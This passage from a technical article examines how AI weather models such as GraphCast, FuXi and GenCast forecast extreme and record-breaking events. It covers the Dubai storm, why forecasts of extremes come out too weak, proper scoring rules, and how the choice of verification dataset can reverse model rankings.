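| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

Five days ahead, all three models predicted the timing to within 12 hours. GraphCast underestimated the total rainfall from 15 to 17 April by about 10% and AIFS by about 15%.

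The Dubai storm's pressure pattern was well within the local range. The low-level wind from the south was unusually strong and the humidity unusually high, but neither was unprecedented. Together, they carried more moisture northwards than at any time in the local training data.

These forecasts were good but not better than physics-based ones. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that from 6 April onwards, ten days before the storm, the average of the IFS ensemble reached or exceeded the highest value in ECMWF's forecasts for past years. AIFS picked up the extreme rainfall one to two days later. An experimental AI ensemble, run on a coarse 111-kilometre grid, was about a day and a half later than the IFS ensemble. For an airport or a hospital, that delay could be a large part of the time available to prepare.

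ERA5 is also an imperfect record of this storm. Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain in 24 hours. ECMWF's short-range forecasts, which Magnusson and colleagues used in place of an analysis, gave only 48 mm there and more than 160 mm further south. Even on the last day, the IFS ensemble ranged from 20 to almost 200 mm. An AI model can therefore match ERA5 closely and still be far from the actual rainfall at a particular location.

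### Did the models learn from storms elsewhere?

The forecasts for Dubai could have come from extrapolation or from translocation. Translocation is at least possible, because the training data contained many extratropical cyclones between 20 and 50 degrees north that brought as much rain or more. The wettest produced 126 mm in 12 hours.

Sun and colleagues first looked at the effective receptive field, the part of the input that influences a particular output. For example, if *R* is the forecast rain over Dubai six hours ahead and *x* is the humidity at some other place, a program works backwards through the network to calculate ∂*R*/∂*x*, the rate at which *R* changes with *x*. Repeating this for every place produces a map of how much the humidity at each one influences the forecast.

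In GraphCast's map, the influence on Dubai's rain was strongest near Dubai but covered the entire globe, while in AIFS's map it covered a broad band of latitudes. Some of this influence cannot be physical, because it extended as far as the eastern Pacific, and even sound, at about 300 m/s, travels only about 6,500 kilometres in six hours.

The maps are only indirect evidence of translocation. They show which places' current weather affects a forecast, but not which past storms shaped the network's weights. A network could also apply what it learned in one region to another without distant weather affecting the forecast, because it uses largely the same weights everywhere.

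A second experiment tested translocation more directly. Sun and colleagues edited the training data so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never had more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours, left the data for Dubai unchanged, and fine-tuned GraphCast on the result. The model's forecast for Dubai fell from over 50 mm to just above 30 mm, although the edit should have made little difference if the model had extrapolated from local storms. The model still predicted the correct pressure and wind patterns, and its global accuracy hardly changed in 72 test forecasts.

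This is good evidence that rain in other regions affects GraphCast's forecasts for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. The edited data contained storms that should have produced heavy rain but had no more than 30 mm, so the fine-tuning taught the model a false limit. A model never trained on heavy rain from such storms might behave differently. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous test would require retraining GraphCast from random weights without the stronger storms, as they did with FourCastNet, but this would be very expensive.

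In October 2026, the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth publicised the idea under the headline *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events by Learning from Other Regions*. The last phrase is an essential qualification, because neither the cyclone experiment nor the Dubai study supports the claim for a storm without a strong counterpart anywhere in the training data.

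### Heavy rain within the training range

GraphCast can underpredict heavy rainfall even when its training data include heavier events. Sun and colleagues also tested it on the five heaviest rainfalls from extratropical cyclones in 2020–2023 between 20 and 50 degrees north. Each brought roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, well below the 126 mm maximum in the training data, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. For a storm over Florida in December 2023, it forecast close to 60 mm, compared with 90 mm in ERA5.

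The success in Dubai looks less surprising because, although the storm was extreme for Dubai, its 60 mm was about as much as GraphCast forecast for any of these five. Anyone judging a model should compare an event with both the training data and the highest values the model has previously forecast at the same lead time. A model whose five-day forecasts never exceed 60 mm will not trigger an alert set at 80 mm, even if it was trained on many 100 mm storms.

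Sun and colleagues take the five failures as further evidence against extrapolation, since a model that underestimates storms within its training range is unlikely to do well beyond it. The inference is reasonable, but five storms are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they turned out to be extreme. They also did not run a physics-based model on the same storms, so part of the shortfall may be due to the difficulty of predicting such rain five days ahead.

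### Why forecasts of extremes are too weak

Forecasts of extremes can come out too weak because the training data contain too few examples, a problem called data imbalance. There are no examples at all of events stronger than those in the data. Training reduces the average error over all places and times, and strong storms make up very little of that average. The core of a tropical cyclone, about 200 kilometres across, covers roughly 50 of about a million cells in a global grid with a spacing of 0.25 degrees, so a network can get the core badly wrong without much effect on its overall error.

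Another cause is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns well and fine detail poorly. A weather map can be split into waves of different lengths, called its spectrum, and the short waves carry the fine detail. In GraphCast and FuXi forecasts, the short waves are too weak even after one day, especially for rain. Heavy rain is often concentrated in small areas, so weakening the short waves lowers the peak rainfall in the forecast.

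Training on squared error makes this worse. Suppose 40 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring cells, with equal probability. If a model puts all 40 mm in one cell, its total squared error is zero when it is right and 40² + 40² = 3,200 when it is wrong, an average of 1,600. If it puts 20 mm in each cell, the error is always 20² + 20² = 800. The second forecast gets a better average score, but its peak is half as high as the real one. When the first forecast is wrong, it is penalised both where it put the rain and where the rain fell, which meteorologists call the double penalty.

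Small features are also harder to predict than large ones, so the uncertainty about their position grows with lead time. Training a model over many consecutive steps therefore encourages it to smooth these features out. GraphCast's training covered up to three days of consecutive steps, while FuXi's covered up to 13 days for its longest forecasts. Sun and colleagues suggest that this difference contributed to FuXi's greater smoothing.

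FuXi forecast about 25 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, which was more than the local training maximum. The storm was equally rare in both cases, so smoothing explains the low five-day forecast better than a lack of examples does. FourCastNet's failure on Category 5 cyclones, however, suggests a lack of examples. The models trained on full data had the same design and would have had much the same spectral bias, but they did far better than the models trained without strong cyclones.

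A forecaster could use this difference as a rough guide to why a forecast is too weak. If forecasts of an extreme strengthen as the event approaches, smoothing may have weakened the earlier ones. If a forecast weakens a storm that is already at record strength, and physics-based models do not, the more likely cause is a lack of comparable storms in the training data.

Developers can address these problems in different ways. Diffusion, the method GenCast uses, appears to reduce spectral bias considerably. Giving rare events more weight in training can help with data imbalance, but only if the training data contains examples of them. If it contains none, developers may have to add simulated extremes.

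### From FourCastNet to current models

FourCastNet is an early AI weather model, and its design may be unusually poor at extrapolating. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes tests on the extreme rainstorm behind the 2017 crisis at Oroville Dam in California. The researchers altered the storm's surroundings to represent other climates and used a physics-based model as the reference. With FourCastNet's network design, a future climate's effect on the storm almost entirely disappeared from the forecast within 24 hours. But in a milder test based on the past climate, the AI models generally also showed a weaker effect than the physics-based model.

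Sun and colleagues expect current AI models, both deterministic and ensemble, to share FourCastNet's inability to extrapolate, because they learn in basically the same way, from pairs of earlier and later states. This prediction is plausible but untested. The researchers retrained only one model and removed only one type of storm from its training data, and they acknowledge that other extremes might be easier to learn from weaker examples.

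Old and new AI weather models, including generative ones, do share a different fault. In a physics-based model, tiny changes to the starting state grow very quickly (the butterfly effect), but AI models lack this rapid growth. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the fault to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They ran Pangu-Weather's networks separately and found that the one with 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days but lacked the effect. The network with one-hour steps came much closer to reproducing it but was skilful for only 2.0 days. Although this finding concerns the growth of small errors, not the strength of storms, it is a reason to doubt that a new network design alone will fix a fault that comes from the data.

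Some networks can generate storms stronger than those in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainstorm generator trained without the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still produced many storms more extreme than those it was trained on. However, the researchers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and specified that the storm should be extreme. A forecasting model has to predict that a storm will become extreme without being given that information.

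Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, likewise searched for small changes to the starting state that would make a forecast model turn Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into a storm like Hurricane Sandy. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This shows that the model can produce such a storm, but there is no real storm to check it against.

The best evidence for current models comes from record-breaking events. Although physics-based forecasts did better than deterministic AI models in an April 2026 comparison, Van Velthoven and colleagues found AI ensembles better on most records, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the same for heat. These results may be consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a local record often has a stronger counterpart elsewhere in the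 training data, so translocation could account for much of the success. Messori and colleagues note that few independent tests of AI ensembles exist. A direct test would be to retrain a model such as GenCast without the strongest storms anywhere in the world and see whether any of its forecasts reach the full strength of those storms.

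## Scoring forecasts of rare events

Studies of how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather disagree partly because they score the forecasts differently. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models on heat, cold and wind in 2022. All four models started from the same analyses and were checked against the same data. HRES tended to do best on scores that counted only record-breaking cases. The AI models generally did better on scores that emphasised records but also counted the other cases.

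### Checking only the days when the extreme happened

If forecasts are compared only for the days when an extreme event happened, a forecaster who predicts a disaster every day will do very well, because the comparison leaves out all the false alarms. This test can seem natural after a disaster, when people want to know who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, which explains that careful forecasters look bad on such a test and can improve their results by exaggerating.

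To demonstrate this, the researchers simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only a third of the variance was predictable. The "perfect" forecast gave the predictable part exactly, and the "extremist" forecast always added 2.5 to it.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-term average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
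| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecast was about ten times worse than the perfect forecast overall, but it ranked first when only the extremes were counted. If a test counts only days above 40 °C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible temperatures above 40 °C. That average is above 40 °C even on a day when such heat is very unlikely.

One way around the dilemma is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on errors for observed records but acknowledges that this should not be the only criterion. It also compares HRES with GraphCast on cases where both models forecast a record. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but it leaves out every record that either model missed, and those cases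 matter most for a warning system.

### Why a perfect average forecast is too low on extremes

Suppose a day's temperature, measured as a difference from normal, is

*Y* = *P* + *U*,

where *P* is the predictable part, with a variance of 4, and *U* is the unpredictable part, with a variance of 1. Both follow bell curves around zero and are independent. The best possible forecast of the average is *P*. Among the days when the outcome was *y*, that forecast averages

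4 / (4 + 1) × *y* = 0.8*y*.

When the outcome is 5 degrees above normal, the forecast averages 4, and when the outcome is 10, it averages 8, so the forecast is too low by 1 degree and 2 degrees respectively. This happens because very hot days are usually days when the unpredictable part of the temperature was also high. Days with a forecast of 8 turn out 8 degrees above normal on average, so the forecast has no bias that anyone could have corrected in advance.

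Forecasts fall further short of larger extremes even if the model has no difficulty extrapolating. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in AI models and saw it as a sign of a soft cap near the highest values in the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that selecting extreme outcomes can produce the pattern by itself. They prove that, for any forecast situation, raising the threshold for an extreme never reduces an ideal forecast's average shortfall. The proof does not rule out a cap, which would produce a similar pattern.

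The size of the shortfall can help separate the two explanations. Less of the weather is unpredictable a day or two ahead. If the predictable and unpredictable variances were 4.75 and 0.25, the factor would be 0.95, and the forecast would be only half a degree too low on a day 10 degrees above normal. A large shortfall at a short lead time is therefore harder to blame on selection. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap between HRES and the AI models at short lead times, which is some evidence for their interpretation.

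### Average forecasts and single physical runs

A deterministic model trained on squared error tends to forecast the average. If 38, 40 and 45 °C are equally likely, a forecast of 41 °C has an expected squared error of 8.7, while a forecast of 45 °C has one of 24.7. The model will therefore forecast 41 °C, and an alert set at 44 °C will not go out despite the one-in-three chance of 45 °C. Training on absolute error would push the forecast towards the median, 40 °C. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general rule that a score for single-value forecasts is meaningful only if it matches the quantity being forecast, such as the mean or the median.

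Unlike an average forecast, HRES is a single physical run. It shows one course the weather could take, with sharp peaks that may be in the wrong place. An ideal run would vary as much as the weather itself. In the example with variances of 4 and 1, the outcome and an ideal run would each exceed 5 on about 1.3% of days, but the ideal average forecast would do so on only 0.6%.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing HRES, a single run, with an average forecast on observed records favours HRES. This explanation seems incomplete. An ideal single run consists of the predictable part plus a random part unrelated to what the atmosphere will do. On days when the outcome is 10, such a run averages 8, as the average forecast does, but its random part raises the mean squared error from 4.8 to 5.8. Being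 a single run would therefore put HRES at a disadvantage even on the extremes.

If HRES still has smaller errors on records, there must be another reason. It may forecast extremes too often, get more information from its finer grid or match the verification data more closely. The AI models may also fall short of the ideal average. Biegert and colleagues found evidence for part of this. Misses dominated the AI models' scores, while false alarms dominated those of HRES.

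### The Brier score

A fair test needs a score that gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Under a proper score, they do best on average by stating the true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score for an event that either happens or does not:

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 30%.

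| Stated probability | Score if it floods | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe, when every day is scored. If only days with floods were scored, a forecaster could get a perfect score by always stating 100%, so the rule would no longer be proper.

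The Brier score ignores how far an event exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 40 °C, then 40.1 °C and 46 °C count the same. Its values are also hard to interpret for rare events. For an event that happens on one day in 1,000, a forecaster who always states 0% has an average score of 0.001, which looks excellent. Researchers therefore usually report a skill score,

1 − (score of the model) / (score of a reference forecast),

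with the IFS ensemble as a common reference. A skill of 20% means that the model's score is 20% lower than the reference's. It does not mean that the model caught 20% more events. The ordinary reference, how often an event happened in the past, doesn't work for records, because it gives them a probability of zero.

### Scoring the whole range of temperatures

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which also serves to train some AI ensembles, combines the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be *z* or lower, and *y* is the outcome, the score is

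CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

The term **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome was *z* or lower and 0 otherwise. The result is in degrees, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error.

Most of the CRPS comes from ordinary weather. The threshold-weighted CRPS includes only the part of the integral above a threshold *t*, such as the local record:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

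Suppose the record is 40 °C and a forecast gives a 75% chance of 39 °C and a 25% chance of 43 °C. The table shows its scores for two outcomes.

| Score | Outcome 42 °C (record) | Outcome 38 °C (no record) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for exceeding 40 °C | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| CRPS | 1.75 °C | 1.25 °C |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1.19 °C | 0.19 °C |

For the 42 °C outcome, *F* is 0.75 between 40 and 42 °C, where it should be 0, which adds 2 × 0.75² = 1.125 to the score. Between 42 and 43 °C it should be 1, which adds 1 × 0.25² = 0.0625. For the 38 °C outcome, most of the ordinary CRPS comes from errors below the record. The weighted version drops these errors but still penalises the 25% chance of a record that did not happen, which keeps the score proper provided that researchers set the threshold without looking at the outcomes.

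In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the threshold-weighted CRPS restored the correct ranking, with scores of 0.018 for the perfect forecast and 0.575 for the extremist one. But a forecast that always gave the long-term probabilities did almost as well as the perfect one, at 0.019. When extremes are rare and hard to predict, even a proper score may barely distinguish a useful forecast from one with no information about the day. In further simulations, weighted scores were generally no better than unweighted ones at detecting the better forecast.

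### A better score from fewer false alarms

A model can have a better tail score than another and still be worse at forecasting the extremes that happen. Suppose records fall on 2 of 100 days and two systems give these probabilities:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on each of the 2 record days | 50% | 40% |
| Probability on each of the other 98 days | 10% | 5% |
| Total Brier score, record days | 0.50 | 0.72 |
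| Total Brier score, other days | 0.98 | 0.245 |
| Total Brier score, all days | 1.48 | 0.965 |

System B's total is 35% lower, although it gave both records a lower probability. Its advantage comes entirely from the 98 days without a record. That improvement matters because people may stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. But someone who wants to know whether the next unprecedented heatwave will trigger a warning should look at the record days separately.

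This also happens with real forecasts. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over the IFS ensemble in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred. Errors calculated only for events are useful if reported alongside a proper score, which also accounts for false alarms.

### Do the probabilities match what happens?

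A skill score only compares one system with another, so the better of the two may still give misleading probabilities. The occurrence ratio is a simple check:

*Q* = (average forecast probability) / (observed frequency).

In the last example, records were broken on 2% of days. System A's average forecast probability was 10.8%, which gives a ratio of 5.4, and System B's was 5.7%, which gives 2.85. Both systems forecast far too many records. A ratio below one would mean that a system forecasts too few. Some studies invert the ratio. Wessel and colleagues divide the observed frequency by the forecast frequency, so their figure of 1.48 for the IFS ensemble on heat records means that it forecast too few, and corresponds to about 0.68 here.

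A ratio of one does not show that forecasts are accurate, because errors can cancel out. If two records occurred, a system that gave a 100% chance of a record on two of the wrong days and 0% on all the others would have a ratio of one but miss both records. Too many forecasts of records in the tropics could also offset too few in Europe.

The ratio also leaves out severity. To check this, researchers take each event above the threshold *t* and calculate where the outcome fell within the part of the forecast above *t*:

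(*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

If a forecast gives a 20% chance of exceeding 40 °C and a 5% chance of exceeding 42 °C, an outcome of 42 °C gives (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.75. Over many events, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, the extremes are more severe than the forecasts implied.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that a forecast can pass the frequency check and fail the severity check, or the reverse, so an evaluation needs both. A forecast can also be calibrated overall and still be unreliable for extremes, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes. Passing both checks shows only that the probabilities are right on average, and *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) points out that they may still be wrong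 for particular kinds of cases. A warning service should therefore repeat the checks for its own region and season, if it has enough events.

### Fairer scores for deterministic forecasts

Many AI weather models give only one value, so researchers have adapted these scores to them. A threshold-weighted squared error, for example, counts only the part of the error above the threshold. If the threshold is a record of 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C scores 1 when the outcome is 41 °C, and a forecast of 41 °C scores 3 when the outcome is 39 °C. The ordinary squared error is 4 in both cases. Biegert and colleagues point out that this asymmetry may encourage cautious forecasts. The score also favours models that forecast the average, so its bias is the opposite of an event-only test's.

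Another option is to recalibrate every model in the same way before scoring it. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) convert each single-value forecast into a probability distribution, using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts from the same model, and then calculate the threshold-weighted CRPS. The score does not penalize a model that always forecasts 38 °C before a 41 °C day, because a forecaster who knew about this bias could correct for it. The researchers call the score "potential" because it measures how much information a forecast contains about extremes.

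A warning service may not be able to realise that potential. The researchers fit the recalibration to the same outcomes they use for scoring, which a live system cannot do. A service could fit it to past data instead, but the method would then give probability only to values that have already occurred. If those data are part of the history that defines the record, the method always gives a new record zero probability. The score can show that an AI model contains useful information about unprecedented heat, but a service would need another way to turn that information into a warning.

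### Which dataset counts as the truth

Forecasts are scored against a record of what happened, and the two usual choices, ERA5 and the HRES analysis, often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat over land in ERA5 in 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 cases were in both. If the local record is 40 °C, and ERA5 gives 40.5 °C on a day when the HRES analysis gives 39.5 °C, a forecast of 40.4 °C counts as a hit when scored against ERA5 but as a false alarm when scored against the HRES analysis.

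Part of the disagreement comes from resolution, because the HRES analysis has a finer grid than ERA5 and shows more detail in mountains and along coasts. The HRES analysis also comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model. It does not go back far enough to establish records of its own, so researchers usually compare it with records from ERA5. As a result, some apparent records only reflect a difference between the two datasets. Over tropical oceans, for example, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that monthly maxima in the HRES analysis were warmer than those in ERA5 by about one standard deviation of the yearly maxima.

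AI models learn the quirks of their training data, so checking an ERA5-trained model against ERA5 gives it an advantage over HRES. Checking HRES against its own analysis gives HRES an advantage. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of checking each model against its own dataset, so the models were tested on different sets of records. They also tested all models against the HRES analysis. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, switching the dataset reversed the ranking for temperature records, even though the forecasts and events were the same.

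ERA5's analyses for 00:00 and 12:00 UTC use observations made up to nine hours later, compared with up to three hours for the HRES analysis. A test that starts an AI model from ERA5 therefore gives it information that would not be available in daily use.

Weather stations offer a more independent check. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 of them and compared each with its own past records. However, both ERA5 and the HRES analysis already include station data, and a station measures only one spot in the grid cell that a forecast describes. Evaluators should therefore name the dataset they used and report whether the ranking holds with another one.

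### A checklist for reading an evaluation

- Does the main score include days without an extreme? If it doesn't, look for the number of false alarms.
- Are the forecasts of the same kind? An average, a single physical run and an ensemble should not compete on squared error for observed extremes.
- Did the researchers recalibrate the forecasts first? If so, the results may be better than what users receive.
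- How much of the improvement comes from the days when the extreme happened?
- Is the occurrence ratio close to one, and which way up is the fraction? Check the severity of the forecasts as well.
- Which dataset defines the record, which one identifies the events and which one measures the errors? Find out whether any of the models trained on it.
- How many separate events are there? A three-day heatwave over an area 1,000 kilometres square can supply more than 7,000 "records" on a 0.25-degree grid with two readings a day.
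- Does the test match the warning? Average skill for temperature on a 170-kilometre grid says little about a cloudburst over one town.

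## Testing forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Some place in the world breaks a temperature or wind record almost every day, so researchers have compared AI and physics-based forecasts on hundreds of thousands of record values. The physics-based HRES forecast the records of 2020 better than three deterministic AI models did, but for temperature that result depends on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. AI ensembles forecast the heat and cold records of 2022 better than the physics-based IFS ensemble on most measures, while the results for wind were mixed. Very few of these records beat the previous record by a wide margin, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the models would forecast another heatwave like the one in Lytton.

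### The case for physics-based forecasts

Zhang and colleagues took local records from ERA5 data for 1979–2017 and looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke them. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. Each record is one reading in one 0.25-degree grid cell. About one reading in 1,100 was a heat record, too few to have much effect on a model's average error.

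HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi in forecasting the record heat, cold and wind of 2020 at almost every lead time, though the gap narrowed beyond five days. Across all of that year's weather, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better.

The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. HRES's error for cold records was nearly constant whatever the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about as many as the HRES analysis contained.

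The researchers added two checks that do not favor exaggerated forecasts. First, they compared precision at equal recall, and HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at every level. Second, they compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES had smaller errors. The ranking was the same in 2018 and when they kept only the largest record per month in each cell, so it does not come from one unusual year or from counting long heatwaves repeatedly.

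The AI models tended to make mistakes on the same records, possibly because they share training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that a record is unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, but one detail of their test suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Google fine-tuned the operational version of GraphCast on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the records of 2020. The operational models still showed the same growing shortfall, so a lack of examples cannot be the only cause, at least for GraphCast. Forecasting an average would produce such a shortfall, and so would selecting cases because they turned out extreme.

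In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study, calls the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved in the study, also advises against relying too heavily on AI models. But he says the three tested models belong to an "older generation" and newer probabilistic ones may capture extremes better.

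### How the choice of dataset reverses the ranking

When Zhang and colleagues checked all the models against the same dataset, they used only the HRES analysis, which favours HRES.

For example, suppose that ERA5 is usually 1.5 °C warmer than the HRES analysis in a mountain valley. On one day, ERA5 gives 41 °C and the HRES analysis gives 39.5 °C. GraphCast, which was trained on ERA5, forecasts 40.6 °C, and HRES forecasts 39.7 °C. Measured against ERA5, GraphCast's error is 0.4 °C and HRES's is 1.3 °C. Measured against the HRES analysis, GraphCast's error is 1.1 °C and HRES's is 0.2 °C.

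Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same effect in real forecasts for 2020. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of two-day-ahead forecasts for heat records in ERA5. Both columns cover the same forecasts and events.

| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K |
| GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 K | 1.42 K |
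| FuXi | 1.42 K | 1.49 K |

The same reversal appears in two-day forecasts of all temperatures in 2020, not only extremes. Measured against ERA5, the error was 1.60 K for HRES and 0.98 K for GraphCast. Measured against the HRES analysis, it was 0.96 K for HRES and 1.36 K for GraphCast. At this lead time, the difference between the datasets is large enough to change which model has the lower error.

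The share of records that each model predicted also depends on the dataset. Two days ahead, GraphCast predicted 34% of the heat records in ERA5, and HRES predicted 25%. GraphCast predicted 40% of the heat records in the HRES analysis, and HRES predicted 68%. In either dataset, a warning service that relied on one model alone would have missed about a third of the records or more.

Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecast to avoid rewarding exaggeration, but which model does better on these cases still depends on the dataset used to measure error. In the 1,716 cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 K versus 1.31 K), and HRES had the smaller error against its own analysis (0.90 K versus 1.09 K).

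Their finding on wind is more robust. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records, whichever datasets were used to identify the records and measure the errors. When ERA5 was used for both, HRES had an error of 1.35 m/s, compared with 1.50 to 1.60 m/s for the AI models. But when an AI model and HRES had both forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5. HRES is therefore better at forecasting the strength of wind records that happen, but this doesn't show that it is better at warning of them.

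The new test also supports the finding that deterministic AI models forecast too few records, especially at long lead times. Ten days ahead, FuXi forecast 19 cold records and 38 wind records in the whole sample, while ERA5 contained 1,084 and 2,676. A warning system that relied on FuXi's ten-day forecasts would almost never issue an alert for record wind.

This test only approximately repeated the original study, because its coarser grid smooths away many of the local peaks that a high-resolution model can represent. The temperature results show that the original ranking is fragile, but not that deterministic AI models are better.

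### AI ensembles and record heat

An ensemble can give a record some probability even if its average forecast is below the record. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the IFS ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. They also included a statistically corrected version of the IFS ensemble, because weather services usually correct raw forecasts before using them. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's analyses, and the main tests used the HRES analysis as the truth.

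| System | Better Brier score than the raw IFS ensemble, 3 days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| IFS ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. An ensemble can warn of a heat record even when the temperature exceeds all its forecasts. For example, if the old record is 40 °C, the highest forecast is 40.5 °C and the temperature reaches 41 °C, the ensemble gave some chance of a record but underestimated how hot it would be.

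WeatherNext 2 has 64 forecasts and the IFS ensemble has 50, which makes it slightly easier for WeatherNext 2 to include the outcome. However, the corrected IFS ensemble did just as well with 51 forecasts. The raw ensemble's problem must therefore mostly be that its forecasts were too cool or too close together, which a simple correction can fix. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and its Brier score, which also counts false alarms, was clearly worse than those of the AI ensembles.

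The 2022 version of the IFS ensemble may also understate what physics-based forecasts can do. On record days, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases. An ordinary forecast from the ensemble would be warmer than the average only about half the time, so HRES either ran warmer or had better information about the heat. ECMWF has since given the ensemble a finer grid, so a comparison with the current version could be closer.

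The AI ensembles' advantage varied by region. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat extremes by 31–32% in Asia. For records in Australia and the rest of the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, WeatherNext 2 improved the score by 9–12%, and GenCast improved it by only 1–2%. Results for single regions depend heavily on the events of one year, but a service in the southern hemisphere should not assume that the global figure applies to it.

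The choice of dataset also affects the ensembles' scores. When Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead than either AI ensemble. Twelve hours later, when it was daytime over most land, the AI ensembles were ahead. Most of the AI ensembles' deficit came from records that exist only in the HRES analysis. Google had fine-tuned both models on HRES analyses, so they gave these records high probabilities, which counted as false alarms against ERA5. In a test on 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models against the HRES analysis.

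Weather stations are the best available tiebreaker, because none of the models trained on them directly. The AI ensembles still did better, but by less:

- WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% twelve hours later. GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%.
- 50–52% of station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble.

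The gap between the ensembles on this second measure shrank from about 30 percentage points to about 11. Part of the larger gap probably came from the AI models' exposure to the HRES analysis. The figures are high for every system because a thermometer can be in a spot that is hotter than the average for the surrounding grid cell. A town that uses raw forecasts from any of these systems can expect about half or more of its heat records to be hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

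### Deeper records, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the records of 2022: WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini, and two models from academic groups, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. They raised the threshold step by step above the old record. The table shows how much better the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was than the IFS ensemble's for forecasts two days ahead, scored against ERA5. A negative value means the AI ensemble did worse.

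| Extreme | At the old record | At a depth of 2 | Observed cases deeper than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% | 28 |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% | 203 |
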